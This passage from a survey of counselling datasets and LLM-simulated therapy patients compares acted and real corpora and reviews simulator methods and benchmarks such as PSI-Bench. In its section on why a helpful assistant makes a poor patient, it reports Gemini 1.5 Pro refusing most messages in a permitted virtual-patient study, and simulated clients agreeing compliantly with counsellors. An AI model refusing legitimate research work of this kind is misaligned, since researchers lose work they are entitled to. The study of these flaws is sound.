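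The sessions are between actors, according to *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025). The counsellor demonstrates good technique in 110 of them and poor technique in the other 23. These labels come from the videos' titles and descriptions. Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues (2026), in *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment in Motivational Interviewing*, had a judge model score the transcripts, and its scores matched the labels 91.7% of the time. They call the labels coarse and the test preliminary. The test was probably also easy, since videos made to show bad counselling are likely to exaggerate the faults.

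HOPE, another English corpus, has 212 counselling sessions, with each utterance labelled by function, such as asking for information. *GEMCo* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) describes it as demonstrations by professionals, while *AROMA* (Ting, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as counselling sessions transcribed from public YouTube videos. Even clients who were not acting would have known that strangers might watch.

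KokoroChat contains 6,589 Japanese text sessions of an hour each. Professional and trainee counsellors played both the counsellor and the client. According to the abstract of *KokoroChat* (2025), researchers chose this approach because crowd workers need strict training, real sessions raise privacy concerns, and dialogues written by language models lack diversity and authenticity. After each session, the person who played the client rated the counsellor on 20 items, each from 0 to 5, so developers can train only on the highest-rated sessions. For *Multilingual KokoroChat* (2026), researchers used several language models to translate the corpus into other languages.

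Counsellors who play clients bring clinical knowledge to the role, but they also know what a good question is for and how a session should go. They may therefore answer a colleague openly when a frightened or suspicious client would not.

ESConv, described in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021), is a set of English chats between crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. One worker, the help-seeker, first completes a survey about the problem, the emotion and how strong it is. The other, trained as a supporter, explores the problem, offers comfort and suggests action. Each of the supporter's messages has a label for one of eight strategies, such as asking a question or sharing a personal experience. After every two supporter messages, the software asks the seeker whether they helped them feel better. The answers are useful data, but being asked also reminds seekers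 that they are supposed to be improving.

The corpus began with 1,053 conversations, and the public release now has 1,300. Gong and colleagues say the seekers discussed personal difficulties, while Ting and colleagues call the conversations role-play. Either way, the seekers were paid to bring a problem, and the supporters were not professional counsellors.

### Which "human" conversations are acted

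| Corpus | Language | Size | Who produced the client's words | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psych8k | English | 8,187 pairs from 260 recordings | GPT-4, condensing a transcript | Reconstructed |
| CPsyCoun | Chinese | 3,134 dialogues | GLM-4, from a counsellor's report | Reconstructed |
| PsyDial | Chinese | 2,382 dialogues | GPT-4o, guided by a forum post | Reconstructed client, edited real counsellor |
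| Xinling | Chinese | 2,382 dialogues | Clients | Recorded |
| AnnoMI | English | 133 dialogues | Actors in teaching videos | Acted |
| HOPE | English | 212 dialogues | People in YouTube videos | Acted, according to Steigerwald and colleagues |
| KokoroChat | Japanese | 6,589 dialogues | Counsellors and trainees | Acted |
| ESConv | English | 1,300 dialogues | Crowd workers | Paid peer support, possibly role-played |

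Only Xinling consists of complete conversations with people who had come for counselling, and it is the only one that outside researchers cannot freely download. Researchers use the public corpora instead, and sometimes describe them as more realistic than they are. Ting and colleagues use AnnoMI as a human baseline, and their table of corpora describes its sessions as therapy with "real clients", although their text calls them demonstrations. They also describe KokoroChat's clients as crowd workers. Their human baseline for Chinese counselling is a set of 87 dialogues from counselling textbooks, which use them to teach a point.

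Gong and colleagues are more careful. They class AnnoMI and PsyDial as "semi-real" and use ESConv as their public human standard, but warn that its supporters are peers. This choice affects the results because ESConv's supporters talk about themselves in 11.9% of their messages, compared with 1.2% in both AnnoMI and PsyDial, where professional norms discourage it. A simulated counsellor who never mentions personal experience therefore seems unlike a human when compared with ESConv, even though it is behaving as a professional should.

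Clients also differ between the corpora, starting in a negative mood in 95% of ESConv conversations but only 64% of AnnoMI's. Motivational interviewing often concerns habits such as smoking or drinking, and clients may not arrive in distress. A simulated patient could therefore seem too miserable compared with AnnoMI's clients but about right compared with ESConv's.

*PSI-Bench* has a similar limit. Its human reference comes from the Eeyore dialogues about depression, which mix crowd-sourced and acted conversations. The benchmark's developers acknowledge this limit and give privacy as the reason.

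### De-identification and access to real sessions

Before sharing a transcript, researchers have to de-identify it by removing whatever could reveal who the client is. *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks* (2025) used placeholders such as HUSBAND and HOMETOWN in place of identifying details from 77 therapy sessions with six clients. Software can do part of the work. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* used Presidio, a Microsoft program that finds and removes personal details, and transcribed the audio on the researchers' own computers so that no outside company received it.

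Replacing names with placeholders can make a transcript less useful as training data. *Psy-Insight* (2025), a bilingual counselling dataset, uses aliases instead, such as "Smith" for adult men and "Mary" for adult women, because fine-tuned models performed worse when names were masked.

Neither method disguises a story, and neither does rewriting a forum post. Suppose a client says, "My sister was the one they interviewed after the ferry sank." Her neighbours would recognise her, and deleting the sentence might also delete the reason she came to counselling. Qiu and Lan knew of no name-finding software suited to counselling, so they deleted everything the clients had written. When experts compared 500 of the rebuilt dialogues with the originals, they found no private information from the real clients.

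Consent is a separate obstacle to publishing real counselling data. *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics* (2026) uses 106 recorded sessions with 88 patients, who agreed to take part in the study but not to public sharing of their data. Steigerwald and colleagues obtained 124 real email conversations donated by clients of a German counselling service, who may withdraw them at any time. Publishing the emails would make withdrawal hard to honour, because the researchers could not recall copies that others had downloaded.

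This is why much recent work on real sessions has not produced public corpora. PsyDial, from 2025, comes closest to one for Chinese, and Qiu and Lan also released the real counsellors' messages with the clients' messages left blank. Gong and colleagues also mention MentalChat16K, which combines synthetic counselling with anonymised real conversations, and RealCBT, which compares emotional change in authentic and synthetic CBT sessions, both from 2025.

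Companies that run counselling services hold far more conversations than universities do, and they usually share them only by private agreement. For *Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform* (2022), the support platform 7 Cups partnered with researchers and gave them 734 conversations to label. The Korean platform Trost provided 1,448 dialogues for *Conversation Model Fine-Tuning for Classifying Client Utterances in Counseling Dialogues* (2019), but only after personal details were removed. Names were replaced with numbers, and the dialogues came with no information about the clients.

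A company would understandably be reluctant to publish its users' counselling chats. Users wrote in confidence, and if even one client were recognisable in a public file, the company could be sued and lose other users. The chats are also valuable to a company that wants to build its own chatbot. As a result, outsiders can seldom check research on the largest collections of real conversations.

### The case for staged material

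Staged dialogues can be published in full and can include material that would be hard to collect from real sessions. AnnoMI, for example, includes deliberately bad counselling, and few therapists would volunteer recordings of their worst sessions. Role-play also puts no client at risk and lets several counsellors work on the same case, as actors do when they play patients for medical students.

Steigerwald and colleagues also measured how closely staged counselling resembles real counselling. They released GEMCo, a set of 86 German email conversations. Two experienced counsellors wrote both sides of 50 of them. In the other 36, practising counsellors replied over several weeks to trained students playing clients. The researchers compared these with the 124 real conversations they could not release. Software labelled each passage by what the counsellor was doing or what the client was feeling.

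Counsellors used nearly the same mix of techniques in the staged emails as in the real ones. The distance between them was 0.02 on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no techniques in common). ESConv and AnnoMI were 0.27 to 0.31 from the real emails, partly because they are in English and are not emails.

The clients' side matched less well. Real clients wrote 345 words per message on average, those invented by counsellors 214 and those invented by students 139. The students' clients expressed more surprise and less sadness than real ones, especially at the start. Nearly a quarter of the real conversations stopped after one or two messages, while every staged one ran to its end, so a chatbot developer who relied on staged conversations would see no examples of clients leaving early.

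The emotion labels are fairly unreliable, and Steigerwald and colleagues warn that a rare category could differ sharply without changing the overall score. Disclosures of suicidal thoughts are probably rare in such a corpus, so a close overall match does not show that role-players make them the way real clients do.

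## How language models are made to play patients

A language model can play the client in two ways. In script mode, a single model receives the details of both client and counsellor and writes the whole conversation. In turn-by-turn generation, one model plays the client and another plays the counsellor, and each receives only its own instructions and the messages they exchange. The choice affects realism because, in script mode, the model writing each speaker's lines also has access to the other's private details.

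### One writer or two speakers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Cactus*, tried both methods before building a large corpus of CBT dialogues in English. Crowd workers preferred the scripts on most criteria, most clearly on naturalness, meaning how smoothly the conversation flowed. Lee and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write the corpus as scripts, 31,577 dialogues in all.

Each script started from an unhelpful thought in an existing collection, such as "I fell off my skateboard yesterday, I'm a terrible athlete." GPT-3.5 invented a client to go with the thought and filled in an intake form with details such as the client's age and reason for seeking help. It then chose three CBT techniques and wrote a plan for the session. For this step it also had the healthier thought that the client should reach by the end, so the intended outcome was set before the conversation began.

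The crowd workers' preference is weak evidence of realism, because they were not clinicians and had no recordings of therapy to compare the dialogues with. Real sessions often flow badly, because a client misunderstands a question or the counsellor follows the wrong lead. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that real counsellors change their plan as the client responds, while the counsellors in CACTUS keep to their initial plan.

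In an invented example, a client's profile says that he stopped taking his antidepressants a month ago and is ashamed of it. A model that scripts the whole conversation can use this fact when it writes the counsellor's lines, so the counsellor asks, "Have you made any changes to your medication lately?" and the client confesses in his second message. If the conversation is instead generated turn by turn, the counsellor knows only what the client has said, which is that he feels tired and work is busy, and may spend the whole session on his workload. That transcript would be a poor example of counselling, but it would show how easily a counsellor can miss something, which a script can hide.

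*CCD-CBT* (2026) raises the same objection, citing 2024 research that found all-knowing simulations produce "unrealistically successful" interactions. Its method hides the client's inner state from the model that plays the therapist. A third model infers the client's probable beliefs from the conversation and guides the therapist. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues in support of scripts, although its title includes the phrase "misleading success".

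A single prompt for both speakers can also limit how much the client resists. The prompt in *PSY-STEP* (2026) lists the client's automatic thoughts, the quick judgements that come to mind in a difficult moment, and describes the client as aware of them. That is reasonable later in a session, after the counsellor has drawn the thoughts out. But the prompt allows the client only "mild hesitation or ambivalence" about changing these thoughts, so no client in these dialogues refuses outright.

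Generating a session turn by turn keeps the client's private information from the therapist, but it does not make the two speakers independent. In *MyMentorLLM*, Rizzi, Grecucci and Stella (2026) generated 2,100 CBT sessions between a simulated patient and a simulated trainee therapist. The two ran separately and shared only their messages, but the same model played both parts in every session. They therefore had the same vocabulary, the same knowledge of therapy and probably the same standard for whether a conversation was going well.

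A chatbot has to write its own replies, so testing one requires generating the conversation turn by turn. Lee and colleagues trained their counselling model on scripts, but tested it with GPT-3.5 playing the client one message at a time.

Developers also choose which dialogues to keep, and this can remove some of the realism. Lee and colleagues dropped dialogues shorter than 20 turns or longer than 35. They then used GPT-3.5 to score the counsellor on six items from the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of a CBT therapist's skill, and dropped any dialogue that averaged below 5 out of 6. This threshold is very high, given that the 413 community clinicians whose recordings Rizzi and colleagues used as a human benchmark had a median score of 2 for setting an agenda, another item on the scale. Counsellors find it harder to score well with clients who argue or refuse, so filtering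 by score probably removed difficult clients more often than easy ones.

The patients in MyMentorLLM can walk out on a dismissive therapist. However, Rizzi and colleagues excluded transcripts that were too short, which may have removed some of the walkouts. Steigerwald and colleagues found that real clients also leave early.

### Why a helpful assistant makes a poor patient

Companies train chat models to be helpful and harmless, which means giving complete, clear and polite answers, avoiding dangerous subjects, and offering support to anyone who seems to be at risk. But a depressed patient may be vague, irritable and convinced that nothing will help, so a model that plays one has to act against its training.

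The most familiar finding is that simulated clients are agreeable. Lee and colleagues found that they were consistently positive and gave compliant replies such as "I am willing to try it." *PatientAct* (2026) calls this a persistent finding and adds that simulated clients often resolve their core problems within a single session. The model probably goes along with a counsellor's suggestions as an assistant normally goes along with a user's.

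Simulated patients also show too much self-insight. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about therapy, and many profiles describe the patient's problems in clinical terms. In one of Lee and colleagues' trials, the profile included "labelling", the CBT term for defining oneself by a single act or trait, and the simulated client told the counsellor, "It might be labeling." Real clients tell detailed stories about what has happened to them and don't use the terminology. In *PATIENT-Ψ* (Wang, Milani and colleagues, 2024), mental health practitioners talked to a GPT-4 patient whose prompt contained only a general description of depression or anxiety. They found it too forthcoming, and one said it was "almost like doing therapy with a therapist".

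Simulated patients can also be too fluent. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Training Tool in Clinical Psychology* (2026), participants who practised on an AI client found its language too formal and its answers fast and highly detailed, whatever they asked. One thought it "opened up a little bit quicker than a regular person". Trainees need practice with vague and hesitant answers, but training a model to be an assistant discourages such answers.

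The fault that matters most for safety work is that models tend not to voice despair. *PSI-Bench* notes that safety training limits how well models can imitate depressive speech. In a more extreme case, when Petrizzo (2025) tried to build virtual patients with several models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected most of the messages, even though Petrizzo had specified its safety settings and accepted the warnings. Newer models are less strict. A later Gemini model played a severely depressed patient for Rizzi and colleagues, but their prompt still needed rules to stop patients from saying they were AI.

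A softened portrayal of a patient is harder to notice than a refusal. Suppose a profile describes a man who believes that his family would be better off without him. A model that avoids such talk may have him say only that things have been hard lately and he hopes talking will help. The chatbot under test replies kindly and passes, although it never received a message that called for a risk assessment.

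Developers can't simply remove the safety training, because the same model should offer help when a user's despair is real. They may also want limits on what a patient says to students. Riachi and colleagues, for example, offer trainees a scenario with a suicidal patient, but their prompt limits how the patient discusses sensitive subjects.

### From a short prompt to a cognitive model

The simplest way to improve a simulated patient is to improve its prompt. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Simulated Psychotherapy Client Interactions*, Cabrera Lozoya, Conway and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts for GPT-4 to play two patients, Alice, who has anxiety, and Luke, who has depression. They based the patients on textbook cases and clinical guidelines, and revised the prompts over five meetings with a therapist. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so their software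 stored and summarised earlier messages, which helped the patients remember what they had said.

A prompt can also tell the model to be less agreeable. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes simulated patients that speak aloud, for use in a psychotherapy course. Its example instructions include meeting encouragement and suggested solutions "with hesitation, doubting their significance" and letting the patient's voice break as if holding back tears. Lee and colleagues gave each client a positive, neutral or negative attitude. Clients with a negative attitude could be sarcastic, defend their behaviour or change the subject.

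When a language model playing a patient is instructed to doubt every suggestion, its resistance does not depend on what the counsellor does. It will doubt a thoughtful suggestion as firmly as a careless one, so a trainee or developer can learn little from its reaction about the quality of the counselling.

PATIENT-Ψ gives the patient reasons for its behaviour. It is a tool for training CBT therapists, and it builds each patient from a cognitive model, a chart that therapists use to link a person's past, beliefs and reactions to events. GPT-4 Turbo summarised transcripts of CBT sessions, and two clinical psychologists used the summaries as inspiration for 106 fictional charts. Wang, Milani and colleagues illustrate the method with a woman who gave up a trip to the cinema:

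| Part of the chart | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant history | Past events that affect her now | Her aunt died, and she had not fulfilled her aunt's last request |
| Core beliefs | Deep convictions about herself | She is bad and worthless |
| Intermediate beliefs | Rules that follow from the core beliefs | She is responsible for other people and must meet their expectations |
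| Coping strategies | Ways of managing distress | She takes on too much in order to help others |
| Situation | The event that sets off a reaction | A friend calls for support as she is going to see a film |
| Automatic thoughts | What comes to mind at once | She has to skip the film, but she really wants to see it |
| Emotions | What she feels | Guilt, sadness, loneliness and shame |
| Behaviour | What she does | She struggles with the choice, then gives up the film |

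When a trainee asks the simulated patient what went through her mind during the call, she says that it's complicated and that she had to do it, then adds, "I guess it's just my own problem. Things are wrong with me..." She doesn't mention her aunt or say that she feels worthless. The trainee has to infer her beliefs from answers like this, and can then check those inferences against the original chart.

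The prompt instructs the model to let the chart guide its replies without mentioning it, and to reveal deeper concerns gradually. It also gives the patient one of six conversational styles: plain, upset, verbose, reserved, tangential or pleasing. The pleasing style makes use of the model's tendency to agree, because the patient may agree with the therapist without understanding or meaning it, and the trainee has to notice this.

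Twenty practitioners compared PATIENT-Ψ with the plain GPT-4 patient on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favour PATIENT-Ψ. The average was 1.3 for both overall realism and conversational style, but only 0.6 for unhelpful patterns of thinking, which the chart is meant to supply. The plain patient lacked both the chart and the six styles, so the comparison cannot separate their effects, though the scores suggest that the styles account for much of PATIENT-Ψ's advantage.

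Practitioners also disagreed about what realism requires. One wanted the patients to use more emotion words, which would make their feelings easier to identify. Another, who works with people in prison, said those clients tend not to use emotion words at all.

Practitioners rated PATIENT-Ψ as more realistic than the plain GPT-4 patient, but two judge models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, gave the opposite ranking. A developer who used a judge model's scores to improve a simulated patient could therefore make it less realistic.

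The psychologists worked from a textbook list of 19 core beliefs, but none of the 106 charts includes the belief "I don't deserve to live," so the set also leaves out an important group of patients. A patient from this set might still mention suicidal thoughts, but nothing in its stated core beliefs would lead it to.

### Rules written from experts' comments

Experts often find it easier to say what is wrong with a reply than to describe a convincing patient in advance. Roleplay-doh, which Louie and colleagues developed in 2024, makes use of this. According to *PSI-Bench*, experts comment on a simulated patient's behaviour, and the system turns their comments into written principles. It then checks the patient's replies against these principles and the patient's profile, and revises any that conflict with either.

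An expert might ask a simulated teenager about school, receive a neat paragraph about exams, friendships and worry, and comment that a boy like this would shrug the question off. The system then writes a rule: "If the counsellor asks about school, answer in a few words and do not explain." It checks the next draft against this rule, so if the model produces another neat paragraph, the check should catch it and the model will try again. An instruction in a long prompt has no such check, and the model may follow it for a few turns and then return to its usual style.

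The method is limited by the experts' idea of a patient. If a counsellor mostly sees talkative clients, their rules will produce talkative patients, and the check will keep them talkative. Even so, the choice of method deserves as much attention as the choice of model. *PSI-Bench* ran PATIENT-Ψ and Roleplay-doh with seven language models and found that the method could matter more than the model's size.

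Rules can also be written as ordinary program code. *Building virtual patients for training mental health professionals* describes a "psychology engine" that combines a language model with code imitating several psychological mechanisms. PARRY's numerical levels of anger, fear and mistrust were an early version of this idea.

### Patients who hold back and patients who change

Mohammadi and colleagues controlled disclosure with profiles that each start from a de-identified case record. A language model turns the record into a life story, adding personality traits and a social background for variety. It then checks the story against the record and divides the story into a ledger of facts. Each entry gives the fact, its time frame and how readily the patient should disclose it. The ledger also distinguishes facts in the record from those the model added because they fit the diagnosis or the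 character.

The patient's prompt does not name the diagnosis. Two psychology experts still reached the intended diagnosis at their first attempt in 29 of 30 interviews with these patients, compared with 24 of 30 when the model worked from the raw case. The patients may have been easier to diagnose because disclosing less freely made the interviews more lifelike. However, the model also used the diagnosis to fill gaps in the record, so its patients may instead have been easier to diagnose because they resemble textbook cases more closely than real patients do. The study did not test the parts of the method separately.

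Rizzi and colleagues' simulated patients open up when the therapist validates their feelings. If the therapist minimises a problem or asks intrusive questions, the patients become defensive or withdraw, and may say, "I don't feel comfortable anymore. I'm leaving." This is closer to how trust works, but the model has to identify which remarks are validating. The simulated patient may open up in response to stock phrases of sympathy that a real patient would find irritating.

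Other simulators also track changes in the patient. The simulator in *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* tracks how ready the client is to change and adjusts the client's behaviour to match, while Steenstra and colleagues gave their patients internal states that shift during a session. A man who sees nothing wrong with his drinking should argue if a counsellor offers him a plan for cutting down, but if he has been thinking for months about the harm it does, he might ask how to start. With a fixed profile, he would respond the same way in both cases.

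*PatientHub* (2026), a framework that brings different patient simulators together, includes a way to test whether a simulated patient reacts to bad counselling. It provides prompts for two simulated therapists: a CBT therapist who shows empathy and asks open questions, and one told to be "cold, indifferent, and sometimes sarcastic" and to make light of serious problems. A believable patient should tell the hostile therapist less. If a simulated patient made the same progress with both, almost any chatbot tested on it would look competent.

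### Training a model for the part

Prompts and rules do not change the underlying model. Eeyore, a 2025 model, was instead trained to play people with depression. Its developers gathered public dialogues about depression and identified the depressive traits in each one, which helped them select dialogues and write matching profiles. They fine-tuned the model on these dialogues, which made the simulated patients more realistic, according to *PSI-Bench*. They then used preference training, in which experts helped show the model which replies were more convincing.

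Training a model on dialogues in which people are not helpful directly counters the habits of a helpful assistant. But these are the same crowd-sourced and acted dialogues that *PSI-Bench* uses as its human reference. The model therefore partly learns how people perform depression, which would give it an advantage on that test.

A simulated patient also has to remain the same person. In a long conversation, a model may depart from its profile and contradict itself, so that a woman who lives alone mentions the husband she lives with. In 2025, Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reduce this problem, rewarding the model for staying consistent with its persona.

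Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht (2026), in *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training*, built a test of the same quality for VirCo, a German-language virtual client for student counsellors. It has 164 cases, each of which ends with a message from the counsellor that the client has to answer:

- 65 cases ask about the client's life, including facts that the profile does not contain, so the model has to invent an answer that fits.
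- 45 cases check whether the client follows the conversation, for example by repeating an earlier question in different words.
- 54 cases contain messages that a client would not expect, such as insults, garbled text or "Which is the longest river in the world?"

A real client would probably be puzzled by the question about the river, while an assistant would be inclined to name one.

Consistency is easier to score than realism, and the two can conflict. A patient may say at first that she drinks "now and then" and later admit to a bottle of wine a night. Clinicians would expect this contradiction, but a system that penalises contradictions could train the model out of it unless the patient's profile says that she hides her drinking. Scoring consistency still helps prevent implausibly sudden recoveries, such as a man with years of hopelessness in his profile becoming cheerful after ten minutes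 of conversation.

### Excerpts or descriptions

Most of the profiles above describe the patient to the model. Riachi and colleagues also put anonymised excerpts from real sessions into the prompt, so that the model could imitate how patients talk. They cite Petrizzo's finding that models produce more human-like patients from transcript excerpts than from abstract descriptions.

Petrizzo's study does not establish this. Petrizzo either fine-tuned a model on two therapy transcripts or placed the text in the prompt, then measured how close the models' replies were in meaning to the transcripts, using 50 messages chosen at random from the same text. Average similarity ranged from 82% to 93%, but a fine-tuned model can do well on this test by memorising the transcript. Petrizzo also built patients from written descriptions but could not include them in the comparison, because they had no transcript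 to match. The study reports no clinicians' ratings of the patients.

The claim is still plausible, because a description such as "guarded, with low self-esteem" leaves the wording to the model, which will use its usual phrases. ChatGPT's wider vocabulary when Qiu and colleagues gave it real forum posts is consistent with this. A proper test would give the same model the same patient in both forms and ask clinicians to rate the results without knowing which form produced each.

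Excerpts also reflect the circumstances in which the patient was speaking. Riachi and colleagues drew each profile from four to seven sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy, which helps people make room for painful feelings while acting on what they value. Two psychologists who tried the resulting patients found them realistic but sometimes too cooperative, like an "ideal" training case with previous experience of therapy. This may be partly because the real patients had probably learned by their later sessions how this kind of therapist expects people to talk, and the model could copy that. A developer simulating a first visit would need excerpts from first visits.

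## How simulated patients' words differ from those of real people

Software can compare simulated and human dialogues by counting words per message and signs of low mood, or by finding the turn at which a patient stops describing the problem. By most of these measures, simulated patients talk more, recover sooner and differ less from one another than people do. But the comparisons depend on the quality of the human dialogues, and few of those involve people who had come for help.

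### Fourteen simulators and one set of human dialogues

*PSI-Bench*, the benchmark for simulated patients with depression, starts from the acted and crowd-sourced Eeyore dialogues, each of which comes with a patient profile extracted from it. It used these profiles in two simulation methods, PATIENT-Ψ and Roleplay-doh, and ran each method with seven language models, for a total of 14 simulators. One of the seven models, gpt-oss-20b, also played the therapist for all 14. Conversations ran for at most 16 patient turns and stopped earlier if the human original was shorter.

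Five measures then apply to both sets of dialogues:

- Stage: a language model labels each patient message as stuck in the problem, in transition (starting to reflect on it), showing change, or filler.
- Emotional tone: the same model labels each message positive, negative or neutral.
- Vocabulary: how many words a patient gets through, on average, before repetition pulls the share of different words down to 0.72.
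- Length: words per message and words per sentence.
- Depression markers: absolute terms such as "always" and "never", words of low mood, and hesitations.

The clearest difference was length. Human messages averaged 18 words, while the simulators' averages ranged from 64 to 319. *PSI-Bench* scores this difference out of 100 by taking the smaller average as a percentage of the larger, so a simulator whose messages were twice or half as long as the human average would score 50. An average of 64 words scores 28, and 319 words scores 6. The published length score is the mean of this figure and the same calculation for words per sentence, where the simulators were closer to the human average (15 to 28 words against 9), so the published scores range from 21 to 44.

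Simulated users generally seem to write long messages. In customer service, *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports a median of 19 words for real users and 111 for simulated ones. Instructions can help. The simulated users in *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for chatbots, wrote several paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely until the developers told them how to write.

Simulated patients also stopped describing their problems too early, mostly by about turn 3, whereas over 40% of the human patients were still describing theirs throughout the first 16 turns. The simulators' tone started almost entirely negative and turned positive from about the fourth turn. At any given turn, 30–50% of the human patients were neutral, and many of their messages were filler such as "yeah, I guess", which the simulators hardly ever produced after the opening. Because every simulator had this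 fault, the developers dropped filler and neutral messages before ranking the simulators, so the ranking leaves out one of the easiest differences to notice.

The simulated patients also differed little from one another. Some human patients repeated themselves a lot and others hardly at all, so their vocabulary scores varied widely. Nearly all the simulated patients scored high, within a narrow band. One model playing a hundred different people apparently uses much the same range of words for each, whatever their profile.

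Simulated patients used depression markers in a larger share of their messages than real people did, but less densely. Suppose a real person sends ten messages of 18 words, and four of them contain six markers in total, or 33 per thousand words. A simulated patient sends ten messages of 100 words, and nine of them contain 15 markers in total, or 15 per thousand. The simulated patient sounds a little depressed in nearly every message, while the real person might write "I always ruin everything" and then change the subject. Longer messages have more chances to include a marker, which partly explains why more of the simulated patients' messages contain one, but it doesn't explain the lower density.

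### Method, model size and the professionals' check

PATIENT-Ψ scored higher than Roleplay-doh with six of the seven models and practically tied with it on the seventh. Larger models were not reliably better. The top simulator ran on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and gpt-oss-20b beat the much larger gpt-oss-120b under both methods. Under Roleplay-doh, however, the 70-billion-parameter Llama beat the 8-billion one. The developers suspect that larger models write patients who are too coherent and too self-aware. The top simulator was still far from human, scoring 62 out of 100 overall and only 28 for length.

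All seven models date from 2025 or earlier. *The Average Patient*, which compared answers to symptom questionnaires, included newer models such as GPT-5.2 and also found that larger models in the same family did not reliably produce more varied patients.

*PSI-Bench* checked its ranking with 20 mental health professionals recruited online. Each looked at pairs of simulated excerpts based on the same profile and chose the one that better reflected how a real patient would communicate. The two excerpts always came from simulators at least four ranks apart, because neighbours in the ranking often differ by only a point or two. The majority choice among five professionals matched the ranking in 92% of cases (kappa 0.82). Individual professionals agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.43), but a majority vote evens out individual differences.

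The check supports little beyond the broad order of the ranking. It covered twelve patient profiles, the pairs were chosen to be far apart, and the professionals never compared a simulated patient with a human one. Their comments fit the counts, though. They described the weaker excerpts as polished, self-reflective and quick to propose solutions, and the better ones as shorter, simpler and more hesitant. The professionals also labelled messages for stage and tone, and the language model matched their majority label 80% of the time for stage and 85% for tone.

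### What an acted reference can settle

An actor in a teaching film may stay stuck in the problem so that the counsellor has something to demonstrate, and a crowd worker may type less than someone awake at three in the morning. Either effect could shift the 18-word or 40% figure that *PSI-Bench* reports.

Acting may distort less than one would expect, however. *The Average Patient* used a study in which 39 uninjured students pretended to have been injured, to get a tuition deduction, and filled in a questionnaire on post-traumatic symptoms. They answered "not at all" about 0.9 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores. The 17 language models, told to play an injured student, did so at most 0.37 times as often. So people who fake symptoms still deny having some of them, as patients do, while models report nearly all of them. The study was small and covered only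 questionnaire answers, not how actors talk.

The two sets of dialogues also differ in who played the therapist. The real people talked to a human, while the simulated patients talked to a language model, which may have hurried them towards solutions. The developers repeated the benchmark with a second model as therapist and got almost the same ranking, so the result isn't specific to one model, but it could still reflect a tendency that both models share.

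Matching the human averages would not make any single patient believable. Suppose the messages in the human dialogues were reassigned at random, so that each new "patient" got a first message from one person, a second from another, and so on. The averages for length, stage, tone and markers would stay the same, because *PSI-Bench* computes them across all patients. Only the vocabulary score, which it computes for each conversation, could change. These patients would score as nearly perfect, even though one might mention a husband in one message and school exams in the next. A developer needs a separate check that each patient is consistent, such as the consistency cases written for the German virtual client VirCo.

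### The same questions put to people and models

A comparison is fairer when the counsellors are as similar as possible. In *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026), German-speaking trainee counsellors chatted either with fellow students playing clients (64 chats) or with a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, playing clients from the same case studies (74 chats). Software then labelled every sentence.

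The student clients spent 59% of their sentences exploring and clarifying the problem, compared with 45% for the simulated clients. Sentences about solutions made up 11% of the students' total and 18% of the simulated clients'. The simulated clients also used twice as many closing formalities. These results agree with *PSI-Bench* on pace but not on length. Messages averaged 25 words in the human chats and 29 in the simulated ones, counting both speakers, so messages in simulated chats need not be excessively long.

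Trainees also used fewer of their sentences to steer the conversation with simulated clients (12%) than with human ones (23%), presumably because the simulated clients rarely went off topic. Trainees who practise only with a model therefore get less practice at keeping a conversation on topic. Some of the gap may come from differences between the participants, since the simulated chats included students from another university.

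*Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rarer kind of data, transcripts of real smokers talking to MIBot, a chatbot that uses motivational interviewing. Earlier researchers had recruited the smokers online. Zhu and colleagues extracted 83 profiles from the transcripts and had GPT-5.2 play the smokers in conversations with the same chatbot.

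A judge model flagged every client message that contained a fact missing from the client's profile. It flagged 7% of the real smokers' messages and 55% of those from simulated smokers given the whole profile in their prompt. With Evoke-Sim, a simulator by the same researchers that releases profile facts turn by turn, the figure was 47%. The comparison favours the real smokers because their profiles came from their own conversations, so a fact they mentioned was usually in the profile already. Real people also have more to tell than a profile can hold, so inventing facts is not unrealistic in itself. It becomes a problem for testing when the developer no longer knows what the patient's true situation is supposed to be.

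The simulated smokers with the whole profile revealed up to a fifth of their motives, obstacles and possible next steps within the first few turns, much more than the real smokers did. They were also easy to persuade. When Zhu and colleagues replaced MIBot with a counsellor told to be pushy and confrontational, 89% of these clients still committed to a next step. None of the Evoke-Sim clients did, partly because Evoke-Sim's rules make clients refuse or object when a counsellor breaks the principles of motivational interviewing. No real smokers talked to the hostile counsellor, so we don't know how many would have committed.

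Readers may miss differences between simulated patients' words and people's that software finds easily. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) took practice consultations about breathing problems, in which junior doctors had played the patients, and had GPT-4o answer the doctors' questions. Its answers were more formal than the human ones, with more uniform vocabulary and less varied emotion. Fifty psychology undergraduates then read examples of both. Without help, they recognised only 32% of the simulated answers as a computer's. Half of the students got a hint that computers avoid repeating words and saying "um", and the students given the hint recognised 52%.

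### Emotional course in cognitive behavioural therapy

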